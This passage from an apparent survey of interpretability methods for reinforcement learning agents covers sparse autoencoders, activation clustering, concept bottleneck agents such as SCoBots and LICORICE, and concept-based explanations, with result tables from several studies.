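In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a task where they knew what the agent had to work out. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts objects on a board into four buckets, and the game accepts only moves that fit a rule the agent never sees. The experiment used two rules, each assigning every shape to a bucket.

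| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules conflict for every shape, so a sensible agent tries one and switches to the other if the game rejects its first move. The trained agent often did this.

The agent is a small transformer whose input includes its last eight moves and their results. It first learned to imitate successful moves from a scripted program, then learned from rewards with A2C, a model-free actor-critic algorithm. The researchers trained autoencoders only on the finished agent, so they cannot tell whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced a given feature.

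The autoencoder had an extra loss that trained it to predict the agent's move scores. This makes its features more relevant to the agent's behaviour, but the method isn't purely label-free, because those scores served as training targets.

Tan and colleagues interpreted the features by matching them to concepts they had defined themselves, the shape and the bucket that the agent chose. For each concept, they selected all features that were at least 80% precise and measured how often at least one of these was active when the concept was present. This was 79% of the time for shapes and 100% for buckets.

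The perfect score for buckets is weaker evidence than it looks. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features' false positives add up. If the agent uses each bucket in a quarter of its moves, each group is active in about half of all decisions. The extra loss also pushed the autoencoder to keep information about the agent's moves, which include the bucket.

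Some single features are more informative. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeds only under rule 2, and it succeeded about half the time. That pattern is consistent with the agent trying out rule 2. The researchers did not edit the feature to test whether it influences which rule the agent tries.

### Clusters in Procgen agents

Researchers grouped model-free agents' activations without labels before they used sparse autoencoders. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) built on the earlier t-SNE maps of Atari agents. In a game with fixed scenes, states may be close together on such a map simply because their pixels are similar. The researchers therefore trained their agents on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels, using the model-free algorithm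 PPO.

One study added a module to an agent that compresses its activations to two dimensions and assigns each state to one of eight clusters. The module trains along with the agent, and the cluster number feeds back into the policy. The researchers then described each cluster in words. In Ninja, where the player jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right, they described one cluster as "The agent moves towards the right edge of the scene and touches the mushroom".

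Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5, including that each cluster consistently showed the same skill. The average ratings for three games ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. People may find a common theme in almost any set of clips from a simple game, so ratings of randomly grouped clips would have shown how much of this agreement came from the clusters.

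The clusters revealed a mistake by the agent. In one episode it walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time while its state stayed in the mushroom cluster, although no mushroom was visible. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the wall at the right edge had triggered the behaviour. A researcher who had probed only for "a mushroom is visible" might have missed the mistake.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning agents group states by meaning on their own, but their design only partly supports this. The results describe an agent trained with a module whose loss makes clusters denser, and their t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters. Each state also belongs to only one cluster, whereas an autoencoder can describe a state with dozens of features at once.

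### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

To find what fine-tuning with rewards adds to a language model, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a single autoencoder for the original model and all its checkpoints. Separate autoencoders would number their features differently, so feature 12 in one would not correspond to feature 12 in another.

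The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that learns from rewards and uses no explicit model for planning. About ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active marked arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of new steps, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active.

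They then added the strengthened features' directions to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% of the model that had learned from rewards. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so the short training had mostly taught the model to put answers in a form the grader could read. After 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

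The same design would suit an agent that starts from random weights. With a shared autoencoder, researchers could see when each feature appears during training without using labels. They could then compare the order in which features appear in an AlphaZero-style agent and a model-free agent that play the same game.

Robot controllers are a less useful comparison. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on a robot controller's activations from 500 task attempts, to look for patterns that precede success and failure. Most controllers of this type learn by imitating demonstrations, as π0.5 did, so their features reveal little about what a network learns from rewards.

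### Features still need names

Label-free methods change when researchers need a vocabulary, but most of these studies still relied on one.

| Study | Agent's training | Source of a feature's meaning | Main test of that meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Self-play with tree search | Example positions, with a loose description | Teaching student networks and grandmasters |
| Lin and colleagues | Self-play with tree search | Hand-written chess rules | Precision, recall, ratings and removal of features |
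| DuPlessie | Deep Q-learning | Inspection of game frames | Effect of removing a feature on action values |
| Tan and colleagues | Imitation, then A2C | Match with the shape and bucket chosen | Precision and recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO, with a clustering module | Researchers' descriptions of clips | Ratings by 15 people |

The chess features have the strongest support because a program can check a chess rule on millions of positions, whereas DuPlessie had to judge features one at a time. Some of this gap could be closed with little work, because Anand and colleagues' software already returns the positions of the ghosts and the player in Ms. Pac-Man. A program could use them to search for rules that match a feature, such as "a ghost is within ten pixels". It would still have no rule for a more strategic feature, such as one that tracked luring the ghosts away from a power-up.

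Names can also be misleading, because a feature that matches a concept may contribute little to behaviour, as removing such features from π0.5 showed. A good description also does not show that the network learned anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a study titled "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers". None of the reinforcement learning results in the table includes a matching autoencoder for an untrained agent, although Anand and colleagues' Atari probes showed that untrained agents can be a strong baseline.

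Human vocabulary may also describe strong networks poorly. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may have discarded these concepts after using them, or they may represent the game in ways that people have no words for. In the second case, matching features to human rules would leave the most interesting features unnamed.

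Schut and colleagues' teaching test avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to name the concept. It would also work on a model-free agent. A researcher could collect states in which a feature is active, train an early checkpoint to copy the final agent's actions in some of them, and test it on the rest. If the checkpoint learned more from these states than from random ones, the feature would mark a teachable skill, whether or not anyone could describe it. A person who wanted to learn that skill would have to work it out from examples, as the grandmasters did.

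## Agents built to reason in named concepts

Researchers can choose named concepts before training and make the agent use them, which removes the need to name its features afterward. A concept bottleneck does this with a layer between the input and the action that has a unit for each concept. In this line of work, model-free agents have been studied more than AlphaZero-style ones. The best-known bottleneck agents all learn with model-free algorithms, usually PPO.

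### From state to concepts to action

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classifying images. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write the version for agents as

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

where g turns the state s into concept values and f turns those values into action probabilities. Take DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key to open a door. In a simplified version, g looks at the image and outputs "holding the key: yes", "door open: no" and "door is to the right: yes". The second part, f, receives only these three answers and chooses to move right. If two images produce the same answers, f has to treat them identically, however different they look.

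Training adds a concept loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda L^{C}$$

$L^C$ measures how far g's outputs are from the correct labels, and λ sets the weight of that error in the loss. If λ were zero, nothing would train the units to represent the concepts they are named after.

Ye and colleagues note that their method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that can take an extra loss term. AlphaZero's loss could take one too, so the designers probably chose model-free agents because of the uses they had in mind. They mention robots that work near people, healthcare and finance, where someone may need to check or overrule a decision.

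The standard method needs a label for every state the agent meets in training, often millions of states. Most studies therefore use simulators, including Atari games, that supply labels automatically.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari agents called SCoBots, which have several bottlenecks in a row. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, current and previous position, size and colour. The second applies fixed functions to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third chooses an action based on these relations. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, which the researchers convert into a decision tree that a person can read. In Skiing, for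 example, one branch steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the player.

The table gives average scores after 20 million frames of training. For the guided SCoBots, people also removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Random play | Human | Deep PPO agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
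| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 0 | 4 | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The unguided SCoBots matched or beat the deep agent in every game except Freeway, where they were about one point behind. These results don't rule out a performance loss from the bottleneck, because the SCoBots received the objects from the game's memory while the deep agent had to find them in the pixels. The deep agent's scores may also be unusually low. In an older version of the Kangaroo environment, with rewards clipped during training, the same kind of agent scored 13,297.

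The decision tree for Pong revealed a flaw that was not visible in the agent's score. The tree chose moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents dropped to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which made the agents appear to play sensibly.

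This evidence is weaker for the deep agents, because a screen without an opponent is unlike anything in their training and might disrupt their play for other reasons. Even so, the perfect score of Anand and colleagues' Pong agent does not prove that it tracked the ball, since following the opponent's paddle could work nearly as well.

Removing the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects fixed the problem, and the retrained agent could play both versions. Other repairs were harder. In Skiing, the researchers added a reward based on the player's distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. It skied well only after they added a second reward, for speed.

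### Teams of agents

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues used a multi-agent version of PPO to train teams to defend a goal in a game of tag. The attackers followed scripts that sent them left, right or in random directions. The five concepts were the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether it was close enough to tag, and the relative position and orientation of each opponent.

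The researchers compared a strict bottleneck on all five concepts with a looser one that used only the first three but added a bypass of unlabelled units to carry other information to the policy. They mathematically reduced the correlation between the bypass and the concepts to discourage the bypass from duplicating them. The table shows the share of games that the defenders won. The figures in brackets are the results when a program corrected wrong concept values during play.

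| Setting | No concepts | Strict bottleneck | Bottleneck with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.19 | 0.83 (0.84) | 0.51 (0.55) |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.16 | 0.74 (0.80) | 0.55 (0.57) |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.31 | 0.78 (0.86) | 0.32 (0.40) |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.00) |

The strict bottleneck did best in simulation, so concepts can help an agent learn. Part of the advantage probably comes from the labels, which gave the agent information about what mattered that the other agents had to discover through rewards. The best argument for the design is the result on real robots, where correcting the concept values raised the win rate from 0.25 to 0.95, though with only 20 games per model. This suggests that the robots were misreading the scene but would have acted well on a correct reading.

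Grupen applied the same idea to games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments that supply concept labels. The work appeared in a workshop paper, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, and a dissertation, Grupen (2023), *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. The policies were trained with PPO, mainly to show how agents depend on one another.

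In a cooking game, Grupen replaced all the values an agent's bottleneck output about its teammate with fixed ones. One pair's reward collapsed, which showed that those agents were coordinating. Another pair's reward did not change, because each agent was cooking on its own side of the kitchen. The coordinating agents relied almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing. When Grupen trained new agents without that concept, they relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Replacing an agent's information about itself also exposed lazy agents, since the team's reward barely changed if the agent had contributed nothing.

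The dissertation covers AlphaZero too, but without concept bottlenecks. There, Grupen looked for errors in the policy and value networks that search conceals.

*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends concept bottlenecks to multi-agent Q-learning. Its method, CMQ, uses concepts of cooperation to divide credit for a team's reward among the agents.

### Training with a few hundred labels

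People cannot label millions of states by hand, so Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to choose which states are worth labelling. The method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep a random subset of the states it visits, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
2. Train several concept predictors on the labels collected so far, and request new labels where they disagree most.
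3. Train g on all the labels, freeze it, and train f with PPO.

For a concept with distinct classes, disagreement is 1 minus the share of predictors that gave the most common answer. If three of five predictors predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the score is 0.4. If they all agree, the score is 0, and a label would probably improve them little. The steps repeat because the policy reaches new states as it improves. An untrained agent seldom opens the door in DoorKey, so labels collected only at the start would include few open doors.

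The comparison method, CPM, is a single-agent version of Zabounidis and colleagues' model with unlimited labels. The last column shows how much of the maximum reward LICORICE reached with labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, instead of correct ones.

| Environment | Labels used by CPM | Labels used by LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 4 million | 500 | Under 25% |
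| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | Under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | Under 25% |

With correct labels, LICORICE reached nearly 100% of the maximum reward in all five environments. The maximum was set by PPO agents that received the true concept values as input, so the comparison measures the reward lost by having few labels but not the reward lost by using a bottleneck. GPT-4o failed on concepts that required exact coordinates or several frames, and newer models may do better.

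Two later projects reduce labelling in other ways. *CDE* (2025) uses segmentation masks, which outline the objects in an image, as concepts that don't have to be redefined for each environment. It treats a vision-language model's output as noisy training data instead of feeding it directly to the policy. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) puts the bottleneck in a model that predicts which responses people prefer, using concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. It requests the labels expected to be most informative.

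### Explanations from a separate model

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) linked an agent's moves to concepts without changing its network. It also defined concepts more narrowly, requiring them to relate to the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies but "knight on a4" does not.

They worked with Connect 4 and Lunar Lander. Rules written by the researchers assigned concepts to each move, such as "blocks an opponent's win", and templates turned these into sentences. A separate model then learned to place each move and its explanation close together in a shared space, using the loss

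$$(\lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{e} \rVert - y)^2$$

where **s** represents the move, **e** represents an explanation, and y is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. At a distance of 0.2, a matching pair has a loss of 0.04 and a mismatched pair 0.64, so training pushes the mismatched pair apart. To explain a new move, the model retrieves the nearest explanation. It chose the wrong one about 14% of the time in Connect 4 and almost never in Lunar Lander.

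The agent, MuZero, plans with tree search and received an extra reward when the model recognised a useful concept in a move. In Connect 4, it needed about 200,000 fewer training samples with this reward than when learning from wins and losses alone. In Lunar Lander, the extra reward worked as well as the expert-written reward function, which is unsurprising because the concepts came from that function.

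Das and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, who played three games before and three after watching an expert agent. Among 75 Connect 4 players, those who read concept explanations improved more than those who saw no explanation, only the chosen action, or the values of the possible actions. Among 105 Lunar Lander players, concept explanations helped significantly only after the researchers removed less urgent concepts and grouped repetitive steps.

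These explanations can teach people to play, but they are not evidence about MuZero's reasoning. The explanation model receives only the game states before and after a move, so it would give the same explanation if MuZero had chosen the move for a different reason.

### What the bottleneck costs

A bottleneck's performance depends on whether its concepts are sufficient for the task. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed position and orientation from the strict bottleneck, its win rate in two-against-two games fell from 0.83 to 0.23. Delfosse and colleagues say that their objects and relations do not describe a maze well enough for Ms. Pac-Man.

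Somebody therefore has to choose good concepts in advance. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of this by choosing a limited number from a list of candidates. A concept is worth keeping if the agent would otherwise confuse states that call for different actions. They measure the difference between two states by the largest gap in the value of any action:

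$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

Raman and colleagues' algorithm selects concepts that distinguish the pairs of states whose action values differ most. For example, moving up might be worth 0.9 and moving down 0.2 in one Pong state, but 0.3 and 0.8 in another. Each action's value differs by 0.6 between the two states, so an agent whose concepts make them look the same can't tell which move is better. They report that the algorithm recovered sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand and performed as well or better.

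They also prove that the loss in value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest difference between any two states with the same values for the chosen concepts. This bound is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 it equals 20,000ε, and if each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.005. The method still needs people or a language model to supply a list of candidate concepts.

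The third drawback is leakage, in which concept units carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. In DoorKey, g might output 0.91 for "door open" when the exit is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. A person reads both as "open", but f can use the difference to choose a direction. Training g and f together encourages leakage because the reward then also shapes the concept values. LICORICE freezes g, which prevents the reward from shaping them directly, and rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. A bypass openly gives f information outside the named concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues expect a larger bypass to make the agent less interpretable.

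A bottleneck helps people only if they understand its concepts the way the network uses them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes this a condition for calling the explanations interpretable. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, calls for more studies of whether bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are useful to people.

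### A different question from probing

A probe tests whether a network learned a concept it was not explicitly trained to represent. In a bottleneck agent, the concept loss trains the network to represent the concept, so finding it there does not show that the agent would have learned it otherwise. The foraging agents in ForageWorld show the effect of such a loss, because their position was decodable only when training included a loss for predicting it. A bottleneck also cannot reveal concepts that its designers left out, such as the unfamiliar chess ideas that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero.

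Bottleneck agents make it easier to tell which of the available concepts a policy relies on. If the bottleneck is strict and has no leakage, the policy chooses actions from the concept values alone, so changing one value tests only that concept. Edits to Sokoban agents were harder to interpret because those networks may keep several copies of a plan.

In *Perspectives For Direct Interpretability In Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for explaining trained agents directly, because built-in interpretability is limited in how well it scales to complex tasks. The two approaches can still work together. The Pong tree suggested a hypothesis about ordinary deep agents that researchers could then test by hiding the opponent. Researchers could also reuse concept labels. DoorKey already has 12 concepts with exact labels from its source code, so a researcher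 could probe an ordinary PPO agent there to see which concepts it learns from reward alone.
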